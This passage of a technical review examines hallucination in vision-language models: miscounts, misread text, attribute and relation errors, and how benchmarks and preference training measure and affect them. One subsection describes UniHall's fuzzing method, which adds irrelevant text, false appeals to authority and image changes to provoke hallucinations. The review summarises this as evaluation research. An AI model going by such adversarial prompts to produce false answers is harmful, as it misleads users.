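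Xiao, Kim and colleagues also tested RLAIF-V's 12B model this way, providing the breakdown by type that *RLAIF-V* lacks. Compared with OmniLMM, relation accuracy rose from 80.7 to 85.7 and existence accuracy from 85.6 to 86.1, while attribute accuracy fell from 94.2 to 90.2. However, the attribute and existence columns may be swapped, because attribute accuracy is 7 to 12 points above existence accuracy in all five untrained models, unlike in the other AMBER results. If so, existence accuracy fell instead, but either way RLAIF-V's feedback did not improve all three types.

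### Do fewer detail errors mean fewer invented objects?

Object accuracy rose after FINER-Tuning, for example on RePOPE. The training data includes questions about absent objects, which could explain the improvement on their own. If training on details caused it instead, the improvement would support the argument that different errors have a shared cause.

Xiao, Kim and colleagues trained InternVL3.5-8B on one kind of question at a time, with 160,000 examples in each run. The first four columns of scores are from FINER-CompreCap.

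| Training questions | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions | RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 71.9 | 49.8 | 25.5 | 91.5 |
| Objects only | 78.8 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 28.7 | 93.5 |
| Attributes only | 71.3 | 76.7 | 56.8 | 26.5 | 91.5 |
| Relations only | 69.2 | 73.0 | 66.7 | 24.1 | 91.4 |
| "What" questions only | 75.9 | 75.3 | 55.0 | 46.5 | 92.9 |
| All four | 76.5 | 78.3 | 64.1 | 36.1 | 93.1 |

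Training on attributes or relations alone did not improve object scores. RePOPE scores stayed level, and FINER's object score fell by 2.9 and 5.0 points. The improvement after the full training therefore seems to come from its object questions, and perhaps partly from the "what" questions, whose answers often name an object.

FGAIF's results are consistent with this. A model penalised for wrong attributes and relations, but trained without the object reward, had a CHAIRi of 4.7%, hardly better than the 4.8% without any reinforcement learning.

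In the other direction, there was transfer. Training on objects alone raised the attribute score by 4.5 points, almost as much as training on attributes did (4.8). It also raised the relation score by 4.4 points, though training on relations raised it by 16.9. This is a cleaner test than HALVA or oDPO offers, because the object questions leave out colours and other adjectives. (They do keep numbers, as in "two birds".)

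The shared-cause argument does not predict this one-way effect. If the training weakened a general tendency to guess from what usually goes together, attribute training should have helped with objects too. A simpler explanation is that a model has to find the car before it can judge the colour of its bumper. This would explain why recognising objects better also helps with their attributes and relations, but recognising colours better doesn't help the model find objects.

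Another possible explanation for the gains from object training is that it made the model more likely to answer "no". Before training, wrong "yes" answers were much more common than wrong "no" answers, so a shift towards "no" could raise even a paired score. But attribute training also teaches the model to say "no" to false details, and it didn't raise the object score.

These results come from one run of each kind with one model. The untrained model's scores differ by up to two points between this experiment and the main comparison, so only the larger differences mean much. The questions are also multiple-choice, and nobody has counted the attribute and relation errors that these models make in free descriptions. On AMBER, which checks descriptions for invented objects, the share of InternVL3.5-8B's descriptions containing one fell from 49.9% to 47.0% after the full training. Coverage stayed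 almost the same (61.3% to 61.4%), so the model didn't achieve this by naming fewer of the objects that were there. The decline is much smaller than those from RLAIF-V or CHAIR-DPO.

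## Counting errors and misread text

FINER's scores do not separate miscounts from wrong objects, and none of its settings tests whether a model can read text in images. Miscounts and misread text deserve separate treatment because counting and reading require more of a model than finding an object does.

### More than finding the object

To say that an image contains a dog, a model only has to find one dog. To say how many there are, it has to find every dog and keep them apart. Suppose an image shows five dogs and the model detects each one with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. It will detect at least one dog in 99.999% of such images but all five in only 59%. If training makes the model better at recognising dogs, so that the probability rises to 95%, it will find all five in 77%. If training instead makes the model demand more evidence before it accepts any object, the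 probability might fall to 80% and the share of complete counts to 33%, even though the model now invents fewer dogs. (Vision-language models may not count by adding up detections, so this is only an illustration.)

Reading text needs finer detail. LLaVA-1.5 scales images to 336 pixels on each side. If the banner in the dog and bench photograph takes up a tenth of the width, the six letters of CLOSED span about 34 pixels, or fewer than six each. That may be enough to recognise a banner but not to read it, in which case the language model fills in a likely word.

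Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, tested the effect of detail without any training. They used the model's attention, a measure of how strongly it draws on each part of the image, to find and enlarge the region relevant to a question. LLaVA-1.5's score rose by 8.8 points on TextVQA (from 49.3 to 58.1) but by only 2.2 on POPE (from 85.3 to 87.5). LLaVA-1.5 also made far more errors on TextVQA to begin with, so the gap is smaller as a share of errors, with enlargement removing 17% on TextVQA and 15% on POPE. The gap is wider for Qwen-VL, at 19% and 9%, which suggests that extra detail helps reading more.

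Zou and colleagues conclude that many errors occur because the model makes too little use of visual information it has already encoded. In one of their examples, a model misreads the bus number 727 as 720 although its attention is on the right digits. But attention on the right place does not prove that the model encoded the digits clearly enough to tell them apart. Their experiment enlarges a region, which also gives the encoder more pixels, so either explanation could account for the result.

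### Counting in 2024

In *Quantity Matters*, Zhang, Zhang and Wan (2024) asked four models 20,200 questions of the form "How many dogs are there in this picture?" about COCO images. They limited how often each combination of object and number could appear, because otherwise about two-thirds of the correct answers would have been "one". The models' answers were off by 1.8 to 2.4 on average, compared with 3.6 for random guesses between one and ten.

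All these questions were about objects in the image. When Zhang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 7B about absent objects, it correctly answered "zero" 95% of the time. Its average error on objects that were present was 1.84, and the 13B version's was only slightly lower, at 1.80. LLaVA-1.5 evidently counted poorly even though it was good at detecting when an object was absent.

Zhang and colleagues also found that yes/no questions are a poor test of counting. They asked LLaVA-1.5 7B to confirm the true count and, separately, the count it had given earlier. Its answers were contradictory in 41% of cases. For example, it answered yes both when asked whether a picture showed one motorcycle and when asked whether it showed two. It answered yes to 75% of true counts and, judging by its results on a mixed set, to about 46% of wrong counts that were close to the true one.

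This also matters for AI feedback because RLAIF-V's labeler answers the same kind of question about each claim. If 20% of a model's counts were wrong and a labeler judged them as badly as LLaVA-1.5 7B did, it would reject about 11 wrong counts and 20 correct ones out of every 100, so only about 35% of its rejections would be right. RLAIF-V used larger or newer labelers, which are probably better at judging counts, but their accuracy on this task is unknown.

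To reduce these errors, Zhang and colleagues trained three of the models directly on counting. One version of the training used 233,000 plain counting questions. The other combined counting with yes/no questions about a stated number and comparisons of two objects, to teach the model to give consistent answers. The table shows the average error.

| Model | No extra training | Counting questions only | Combined questions |
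|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 1.84 | 1.68 | 1.65 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.35 | 1.63 | 1.50 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 2.05 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

The combined training also raised an F1 score averaged over the possible answers by about 8% compared with training on counting questions alone. But it used 100,000 more examples, so consistency may not explain the whole difference.

After training on hundreds of thousands of correct counts, the models were still off by 1.5 or more. Zhang and colleagues changed only the network that connects the encoder to the language model, which may have limited the gains. Even so, a few thousand preference pairs about invented objects probably would not do much better.

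### Prompts that overstate the number

Some counting errors occur even when the model can count the objects. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) isolates such errors by putting a false number in the prompt. It covers three 7B models (LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro) and uses images from CountBench, a set of 491 pictures with known numbers of objects.

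The researchers first asked each model how many objects an image showed and kept only the images it counted correctly. They then asked it to describe between one and five more objects than were there. For an image of three waterlilies, for example, the prompt might be "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image." An answer counted as a hallucination if it described the false number of objects without correcting the number.

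When an image showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number, but they repeated the prompt's false number in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was off by one. With more than four objects, they repeated the false number up to 80% or 90% of the time, and the size of the error hardly mattered; one model described fifty-nine cats in an image that showed nine.

When asked directly, the models gave the true number a high probability for up to four objects and a lower one for five or more. In Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, a lower probability was moderately correlated with a greater tendency to follow the prompt (absolute values of 0.37 and 0.46), but in LLaVA-OneVision the correlation was weak. A correct first answer therefore does not show that the model was confident in the count.

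To find out where the false number enters the answer, the researchers switched off individual attention heads, the small units in each layer of the language model that move information from one position in the input to another. They did this by replacing a head's output at every position with its average output, which removes what it carries about any particular word. They ranked the heads by how often this changed a false count to the true one, then switched off the top three together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten together in the other two models. The table gives percentages before and after.

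| Measure | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the false number | 42.6 → 1.4 | 56.5 → 3.2 | 64.1 → 10.2 |
| Gives the true number | 45.7 → 77.8 | 37.7 → 70.7 | 30.5 → 70.9 |
| Answers "How many?" correctly | 76.9 → 81.2 | 78.5 → 79.3 | 80.3 → 79.4 |
| POPE accuracy | 89.3 → 89.3 | 85.0 → 86.0 | 86.3 → 87.3 |

Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers lowered the first measure by only 2 to 6 points. The models also stopped describing the extra objects. They could therefore recover most of the true counts from the image, and the heads had been passing on the number in the prompt.

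Many of these heads are in the first layers. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, which have the same underlying language model but different vision encoders, share five of their top ten heads, including the top two. This suggests that the copying comes from the language model. The same heads also affect answers about colour. When a prompt gave an object the wrong colour, LLaVA-OneVision followed the prompt 99% of the time before the heads were switched off and 5% afterwards. The rate fell from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

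Wrong counts and wrong colours can therefore have a common cause, but removing it changed POPE accuracy by at most one point. Counting can improve with almost no change in answers about whether objects are present. The experiment does not test whether improving those answers would also improve counting, and POPE's questions contain no false number to copy. But neutral training prompts such as "Describe the image" would also rarely contain a false number, so preference pairs built from them provide little training against copying one.

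The models' mistakes when asked directly "How many?" are a separate problem. They were 86% to 89% accurate on images with six objects, 48% to 56% on seven, and 72% to 81% on eight. If poor perception were the only cause, eight objects should be harder to count than seven. The researchers suggest that the models saw some numbers more often than others in training. Favoring familiar numbers is a different habit from assuming that a scene contains its usual objects, so weakening one would not necessarily weaken the other.

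### Counting after preference training

The large gain on number questions after HSA-DPO was measured with yes/no questions, which *Quantity Matters* found unreliable. Scores on MMHal-Bench's open-ended counting questions moved in different directions after oDPO, HSA-DPO and AVES-DPO, but the benchmark has only twelve of these questions, which is too few to support a conclusion.

The questions from *Quantity Matters* would make a better test because there are enough of them to detect small changes, and a model gains nothing by saying "no" more often. But they would not show how often a model miscounts in its own descriptions, where it can avoid giving a number by writing "several dogs". A test of descriptions would have to report both how often the model states an exact number and how often that number is right.

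### Reading the likely word

Models can misread text because they are biased toward familiar words. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) edited photographs so that "MOTEL" became "MMOTEL" and "PULL" became "PULLa". Models still gave the original words.

Ordinary reading tests rarely detect when a model guesses a likely word instead of reading it, because most of their text is real words and the guess is often right. Liu and colleagues therefore built TextHalu-Bench from 1,730 samples that include isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. People reached an F1 of 96.8, against 45.3 for GPT-4o. Molmo-D, an open 7B model, scored 67.5 on TextVQA but only 24.7 on TextHalu-Bench. TextHalu-Bench also has more blurred and partly covered text, so guessing does not explain all of the difference between Molmo-D's two scores.

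Liu and colleagues then compared the language model's layers and found that those that attended more to the area with the writing gave less support to the wrong word. Blending a little of the most attentive layer's output into the final layer's raised the TextHalu-Bench score by 5.5 points for the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL and by 4.1 for Mini-Monkey, but by only 0.6 for LLaVA-NeXT. Liu and colleagues attribute the small gain to LLaVA-NeXT's weaker reading ability. That would make sense, because correcting a bad guess only helps if the model has recognized the letters.

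They also trained Mini-Monkey further on misleading questions, which raised its TextHalu-Bench score by only 1.0 point and lowered its TextVQA score by 0.4 points. Since this training helped so little, training aimed at objects is unlikely to remove the habit.

### What counts as an invented character

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, studied documents that are partly unreadable. Their benchmark, KIE-HVQA, has 400 test questions about identity cards, receipts, invoices and similar documents, with blurred, covered or faint text. The annotations put each character in one of three classes:

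- A clear character has to appear in the answer.
- A partly hidden character that a person could still recognise also has to appear, and the model has to flag it as damaged.
- A character that nobody could recognise has to be left blank.

He, Zhang and colleagues use the word "Beautiful" as an example, with the "e" partly covered and the "t" and "i" completely covered. The right answer is "Beau", a gap, and "ful". A model that writes "Beautiful" has invented two characters, even though it probably guessed the word correctly. On an identity card or a prescription, where the hidden characters might be digits, such a guess could be wrong and dangerous.

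The scoring is based on edit distance, the smallest number of characters that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another:

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

If the correct answer has one space for each hidden letter, different answers would score as follows.

| Answer | Edit distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Beau", two spaces, "ful" | 0 | 1.00 |
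| "Beautiful" | 2 | 0.78 |
| "Bean", two spaces, "fol" | 2 | 0.78 |
| Nine spaces | 7 | 0.22 |
| No answer | 9 | 0.00 |

The second answer invents two hidden letters and the third misreads two clear ones, yet both get the same score. KIE-HVQA reports separate similarity scores for clear characters, unclear characters and the final text, but none of these measures how often a model invents characters.

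### Rewarding a blank

He, Zhang and colleagues trained the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL in two stages. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had helped to write. The second was reinforcement learning with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. The reward comes from a fixed rule rather than from a labeler:

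$$F=\sum_i f_i(A_i,G_i)\,\Big(1-\sum_j g_j(A_j,G_j)\Big)$$

Here *A* is the model's answer and *G* the correct one. The *f* terms are the similarities for clear characters, unclear characters and the final text, and the *g* terms are penalties for getting the number of characters in a class wrong. (The pseudocode in *Seeing is Believing?* gives a simpler version, a weighted sum of the three similarities with no penalty.)

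This reward penalises omissions, unlike a reward based on CHAIR. In the "Beautiful" example, leaving out everything gets the lowest possible similarity, and a blank is correct only where the text is unreadable. Marking a character as unreadable is also a claim about the image, which the reward checks.

An object reward could work in a similar way if it gave the model credit for saying that a background shape is too blurred to identify, and penalized it for saying so when the shape is clear. This requires knowing which shapes are clear. He, Zhang and colleagues damaged the documents themselves, so they knew where the hidden characters were and what they had been. A labeler for ordinary photographs would have to decide what is clear enough to identify, and it might make the same mistakes as the model it judges.

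The table shows average similarity on KIE-HVQA in percent.

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 16.6 | 32.8 | 17.0 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B after fine-tuning | 49.7 | 57.3 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

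The size of the gain over the untrained 7B model is uncertain. The published scores for the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model are identical to those for the 72B model in every column, which is probably a copying error.

Some of the improvement may also come from practice with the answer format rather than better reading. GPT-4o scores well on ordinary reading tests, but its similarity on clear characters is only 22.8%, probably because the benchmark asks for an unusual format, with characters sorted by legibility. The trained model had practised this format. Fine-tuning alone brought the average to 52.2%, and reinforcement learning added 5.9 points.

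When the reward covered only clear characters, reinforcement learning raised similarity on clear characters by about a point over fine-tuning alone, to 50.6%, but lowered it on unclear characters by 13 points, to 44.2%. With all three parts of the reward, both scores rose. Training on clear characters can therefore make a model worse at handling damaged ones in the same documents, so there is little reason to assume that training on objects will help with either.

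The full training did not damage ordinary reading. The trained model's scores were within two points of the original's on three parts of OCRBench, a general reading test, with each part scored out of 200.

### Reading scores before and after preference training

The table lists text-reading scores for models trained mainly to hallucinate less. TextVQA, TextHalu-Bench and KIE-HVQA scores are percentages, and the MME subtask is scored out of 200.

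| Training | What the training pairs covered | Model | Test | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENTINEL | objects | LLaVA-1.5 7B | TextVQA | 58.2 → 58.2 |
| SENTINEL | objects | LLaVA-1.5 13B | TextVQA | 61.2 → 61.0 |
| HALVA | objects and other details | LLaVA-1.5 7B | TextVQA | almost no change |
| HA-DPO | inserted hallucinations | LLaVA-1.5 7B | TextVQA | down by 1.6 |
| AVES-DPO | objects, some attributes and relations | LLaVA-1.5 13B | MME text reading | 132.5 → 72.5 |
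| Ordinary DPO | RLAIF-V pairs and text questions | Zou and colleagues' baseline | TextHalu-Bench accuracy | 64.9 → 65.2 |
| Ordinary DPO | RLAIF-V pairs and text questions | Zou and colleagues' baseline | KIE-HVQA accuracy | 43.5 → 29.0 |

SENTINEL comes closest to training on objects alone, and it did not change reading accuracy. The drop after AVES-DPO is the largest relative to the starting score, but the MME subtask is small, so TextVQA would be a more reliable test.

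The last two rows come from an experiment in which Zou and colleagues used 8,000 examples to compare ordinary DPO with their own method, OPPO. The training data mixed pairs from RLAIF-V with pairs about TextVQA questions, so the training partly targeted text. OPPO also trains the model to give a correct answer a higher probability when the relevant part of the image is enlarged, and a lower one when the image is noisy. It reduced the share of AMBER descriptions with an invented object by 9% to 63% in all three models they trained. But on KIE-HVQA, accuracy fell from 43.5% to 31.6% with OPPO. mDPO, which trains on pairs of images, and CHiP did slightly worse than ordinary DPO.

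After training, the models invented fewer objects but scored much worse on damaged documents, even though the training included text. Zou and colleagues attribute the drop partly to KIE-HVQA's long, complicated instructions, which a 7B model may follow less well after this kind of training. This is plausible, since GPT-4o also does poorly on the benchmark, but they do not test it with simpler instructions. The trained models may also have become too cautious and left out readable characters, or they may have invented more of them, and accuracy alone doesn't show which happened.

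Two separate measures would:

$$\text{reading accuracy}=\frac{\text{legible characters read correctly}}{\text{all legible characters}}$$

$$\text{invention rate}=\frac{\text{illegible characters filled in}}{\text{all illegible characters}}$$

Suppose a branch hides the last three letters of CLOSED on a banner. A model that writes "CLOSED" reads all the legible letters correctly but also fills in the three hidden ones, so its invention rate is 100%. A model that writes "CLO" and marks the rest as unreadable has the same reading accuracy and an invention rate of zero. A model that ignores the banner also invents nothing, but its reading accuracy is zero. The first answer would score well on TextVQA, and a test that only penalised invented text would give the other two models the same score.

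None of the experiments in the table reports how often models invent text, so they don't show how object-focused training affects it. KIE-HVQA's annotations already mark which characters are illegible. Testing SENTINEL's models on those documents with simple instructions, before and after training, would give both invention rates.

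## Which errors remain in recent models

Most of the training experiments so far have started from LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023. *FREAK* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes POPE and AMBER as nearly saturated, meaning recent models score close to the maximum. Newer benchmarks have harder questions and often score each error type separately. Recent models still make all five types of error on these benchmarks, but the most common type varies from one benchmark to another because each design catches different mistakes.

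### Errors in free descriptions

For *ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2025), 211 people marked the errors in 6,854 image descriptions by twelve models. They sorted the errors into the five types this report uses and a sixth, "fact", which means a wrong name for a person or place. The table shows the percentage of each model's errors that belong to each type.

| Error type | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | All twelve models |
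|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 30.1 | 27.3 | 40.4 | 41.6 |
| Attribute | 34.7 | 33.8 | 36.7 | 31.1 |
| Number | 10.0 | 9.8 | 6.2 | 10.5 |
| Text | 12.3 | 15.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Relation | 8.2 | 11.4 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| Fact | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

("Object" includes calling a cat a dog, so it is broader than existence errors.)

Attributes account for about a third of the errors in each of the three named models, and relations for 7% to 11%. These are shares of errors, not error rates, so a low share for relations may only mean that the models seldom mention positions. The larger Qwen model has a higher share of object errors than the smaller one, but if it makes half as many errors in total, it still makes fewer object errors.

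The text column is easy to misread in the same way. Text errors make up a larger share of errors for the three named models than for all twelve, most of which are older. Some of the older models write very short captions, which probably quote few signs.

Wada and colleagues relied on people to find and classify the errors because models do this poorly. GPT-4o had an F1 score of only 29.4, even with a human-written description of the image to compare against. Without the image it still scored 27.0, so it was mostly comparing two texts.

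Automatic counts of invented objects have also become less reliable for recent models. *CLOSE* (2026) applied the official CHAIR program to descriptions of 500 images. CHAIR flagged 440 object mentions by Qwen3-VL-8B as invented and 431 by LLaVA-1.5 7B, so the two models appear about equally prone to inventing objects. But 80 of Qwen3-VL's 440 were the word "orange" used as a colour, which CHAIR counted as the fruit, and another 47 were mostly words not used as nouns. The filters that removed these 127 mentions removed only 9 of LLaVA's.

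Two blind checks compared Qwen3-VL's remaining 313 mentions with the images. At least one check found the object missing for 99 mentions, and both did for 58. Therefore, only 13% to 23% of the mentions CHAIR flagged were real inventions. Many of the others used a word in a different sense from CHAIR's. Qwen3-VL also wrote 318 words per description, compared with LLaVA's 92, so it had many more chances to trigger a false alarm.

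False alarms like these could distort training as well as testing. A model trained using CHAIR scores could learn to avoid the word "orange" even when describing an object that is orange.

### Images that contradict common knowledge

FREAK tests whether a model reports details that contradict common knowledge, such as a fox with square ears or a traffic light with red at the bottom. It has 1,799 questions about 1,786 generated images, each containing one such detail.

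Yin, Liang and colleagues first had a language model name an object and give a normal and a false description of one of its features. Image generators tend to draw the ordinary version when asked directly for something strange, so a generator drew the normal version and an editing program then changed that feature. People checked every item and revised the questions.

There are 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 799 open ones. Each multiple-choice question has four options: what the image shows, what one would normally expect, another wrong answer, and "The correct answer is not listed". A language model classifies each answer to an open question as correct, expected but wrong, or wrong in some other way.

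To set a human baseline, 100 undergraduates answered about 18 questions each, so each question got roughly one answer. They knew the images might be counterintuitive, and they got 86.7% right. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model, with 45.5%, followed by OpenAI's o3 with 43.0% and GPT-4.1 with 42.0%. None of the models is newer than 2025, so current ones may do better.

The table shows accuracy by category, in percent. The last column, calculated from the published rates, is the share of Gemini's wrong answers that gave the expected detail instead of the one in the image.

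| Category | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Gemini's errors that gave the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 94.2 | 56.9 | 38.8 | 56 |
| Attribute | 83.9 | 56.1 | 48.2 | 67 |
| Detection (missing or replaced parts) | 86.9 | 47.9 | 50.3 | 71 |
| Position | 88.1 | 43.4 | 39.4 | 81 |
| Analysis (inference from a detail) | 83.4 | 35.7 | 33.3 | 72 |
| Counting | 88.7 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 54 |

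Counting is by far the weakest category, although over 90% of its images show fewer than six of the things to count. People found it easier than most of the other categories. Expectation also explains less of the problem here than elsewhere. When Gemini got a position wrong, it gave the usual position about four times out of five. When it miscounted, it gave the usual number only about half the time. Many of its miscounts therefore seem to be failures to tell the parts apart. (The split is approximate, because FREAK records only the most likely expected answer even where several are plausible.)

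Detection is the category closest to existence errors, though it concerns parts of objects rather than whole ones. Gemini did worse on detection than on attributes or text, so the usual finding that models handle existence best doesn't hold when the question is about an unexpected part.

Yin, Liang and colleagues also tested four open models on some of the multiple-choice questions with the unedited images. Accuracy was 86% to 94% on these images and 34% to 44% on the edited ones. The high scores are weak evidence of good perception, because the expected answer is correct for a normal image and a model could choose it without using the image. However, the models partly registered the edits. Even when they chose the wrong option, they gave the expected answer a lower probability than they did with the unedited image, and most of the difference went to the correct answer.

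A low score on FREAK does not mean that a model gets most details wrong in ordinary photographs. Suppose a model reads a detail from the image with probability *p* and otherwise gives the usual answer. If a share *u* of the details are unusual, its accuracy is

$$1-u(1-p).$$

With *p* at 0.45, the model scores 45% on FREAK, where every detail in question is unusual, and 98.9% on photographs where 2% of details are unusual. FREAK measures how much a model relies on prior knowledge when the image contradicts it. It is therefore a good test of methods meant to reduce that reliance, but a poor guide to how often users will see a wrong colour.

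Asking the models to reason before answering lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 8.2 points in all seven that don't normally reason. Yin, Liang and colleagues tracked the probability of each answer option as several open models reasoned. In over 70% of the errors, the model had favoured a wrong option from the start. In the rest, it first favoured the right answer, but writing something false about the image led it to switch to a wrong one.

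### Questions about a wider range of images

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's internal state can be used to predict that it will hallucinate. They collected 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, including AMBER, POPE and HaloQuest, and used GPT-4 to label the answers of eight open models. In their main tables, the average hallucination rate was 11.9% for questions about attributes, 7.9% for objects and 6.1% for relations.

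The attribute and object labels may be swapped in these figures, which seem to show that attributes are the bigger problem. The main tables list 3,493 attribute questions and 1,622 object questions, but a chart and the appendix reverse these numbers. A separate breakdown by subject also suggests a swap, with hallucination rates of 7.1% for attribute recognition and 10.3% for visual understanding, which includes recognising objects and judging whether they exist. If the labels are swapped, these models hallucinate more about objects than about attributes.

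The rates also look too low. Qwen2.5-VL 7B's rate is between 0.9% and 6.4% on each of the three types, but it got 14.8% of AMBER's yes/no questions wrong in *FINER*'s tests, and 39% of the questions here come from AMBER. GPT-4 was instructed to grade leniently, so it may have accepted some wrong answers.

*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models. Its benchmark, UniHall, has 2,170 questions, about 1,000 of them on objects, attributes and relations. The table shows the percentage of answers that counted as hallucinated under its main metric.

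| Model | Existence | Attribute | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B (Vicuna version) | 23.0 | 46.4 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.0 | 28.6 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.5 | 22.3 | 39.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0 | 26.0 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5 | 23.3 | 28.5 |

UniHall's attribute class also includes errors in number, spatial position and object category, so its attribute column combines several of the error types in this report.

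Relations have the highest hallucination rate in all four newer models, which agrees with *FINER*. Compared with LLaVA-1.6, Gemini 3 Pro has a much lower rate on attributes, almost the same rate on existence and a slightly higher one on relations. The metric may partly explain why Gemini's existence and relation rates aren't lower. Zhou and colleagues warn that it penalises long answers, which Gemini tends to give, because one unsupported phrase is enough to flag an answer. Compared with human judgments, the metric caught about 90% of the hallucinations, but its published accuracy, recall and F1 imply that people considered only about 55% of the flagged answers to be hallucinations.

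The existence and relation categories have about 200 questions each, so each percentage has a margin of error of roughly six points. The gap between existence and relation in the Gemini models is larger than chance would explain, but Gemini 3 Pro and LLaVA-1.6 differ by only two questions on existence, which is within that margin.

The "fuzzing" in the title is a software-testing method in which a program automatically alters inputs until something fails. Here, the program adds irrelevant text, false appeals to authority or distracting elements in the image, and learns which changes cause the most hallucinations. The changes are meant to leave the correct answer the same, but they make the average prompt about 17 times as long. Across all of UniHall, including its questions on instructions and general knowledge, the hallucination rate rose from 28.2% to 34.2% for GPT-5.2 and from 29.8% to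 36.5% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. In one published case, Gemini 3 Flash correctly said that an image contained no car, then said that it did contain one after the program altered the image's style and the prompt.

### One model on four tests

Qwen2.5-VL 7B appears in all three of these studies and in *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on several images at once. The table lists the model's results from each. All figures are percentages, and the last row is 100 minus the published score.

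| What the figure measures | Object or existence | Attribute | Relation or position | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all errors in free descriptions | 27.3 | 33.8 | 11.4 | 9.8 |
| Hallucinated answers, questions from six benchmarks | 6.4 (or 4.9 if the labels are swapped) | 4.9 (or 6.4) | 0.9 | no separate figure |
| Flagged answers on UniHall | 9.5 | 27.8 | 27.0 | part of attributes |
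| Shortfall on several images at once | 34.6 | 60.1 | 47.4 | 72.0 |

The relation figure ranges from under 1% to 47%, partly because the tests cover different kinds of relations. Most of the relation questions in the second row probably come from AMBER, which covers only contact, while the last row covers position. Counting seems to be a minor problem in descriptions but the worst problem when models have to answer with a number.

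The larger models also had trouble counting across several images. GPT-5 scored 78.4 on existence, 67.1 on position, 57.8 on attributes and 49.1 on counting. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.4, 66.6, 57.9 and 57.5 on the same categories, so it did about as well on counting as on attributes. Whether attributes or relations are harder varies by test. Both models did better on position than on attributes here, but on FREAK, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 did worse on position. Existence scores were the highest here and on UniHall, and counting scores were the lowest here and on FREAK.

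### Why the remaining errors do not measure transfer

We can't tell from a recent model's current errors alone whether training against invented objects also reduced other errors. A model that still miscounts may have miscounted more often before the training. Suppose a model now makes 30 object errors and 35 attribute errors in 100 descriptions. If it made 90 object errors and 35 attribute errors before the training, the training did not reduce its attribute errors. If it made 90 and 70, the training may have halved its attribute errors.

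Comparing an old model with a new one doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Gemini 3 Pro differs from LLaVA-1.6 in size, training data and image processing as well as in any feedback it received, and Google has published only some details of its training. A better image encoder could reduce colour errors without any feedback.

UniHall comes closer to a controlled comparison, because Zhou and colleagues tested the same InternVL3.5 models at successive stages of training. The table shows the percentage of flagged answers after instruction training and after the later reinforcement-learning stages.

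| InternVL3.5 | Existence | Attribute | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 21.5 → 25.0 | 39.1 → 37.4 | 41.0 → 40.5 |
| 14B | 26.5 → 28.5 | 36.1 → 34.6 | 35.5 → 38.0 |
| 30B | 27.0 → 27.5 | 38.1 → 33.3 | 39.0 → 37.5 |
| 38B | 17.5 → 22.5 | 37.1 → 34.9 | 38.0 → 36.0 |

Existence errors became more common in all four model sizes, while errors in the broad attribute class became less common. The changes are small (between one and ten questions per model for existence), and the four results are not independent because all four sizes answered the same questions. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the two types of error rise and fall together.

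Zhou and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning aimed at helpfulness makes models hallucinate more. Their results support this mainly for questions that contain a false assumption, where the hallucination rate rose by 8.5 to 10 points in three of the four model sizes. The combined rate for existence, attributes and relations did not rise in any of them. These results also don't show whether feedback about objects reduces other errors, because Zhou and colleagues describe the effect of this training as stronger reasoning rather than fewer invented objects.
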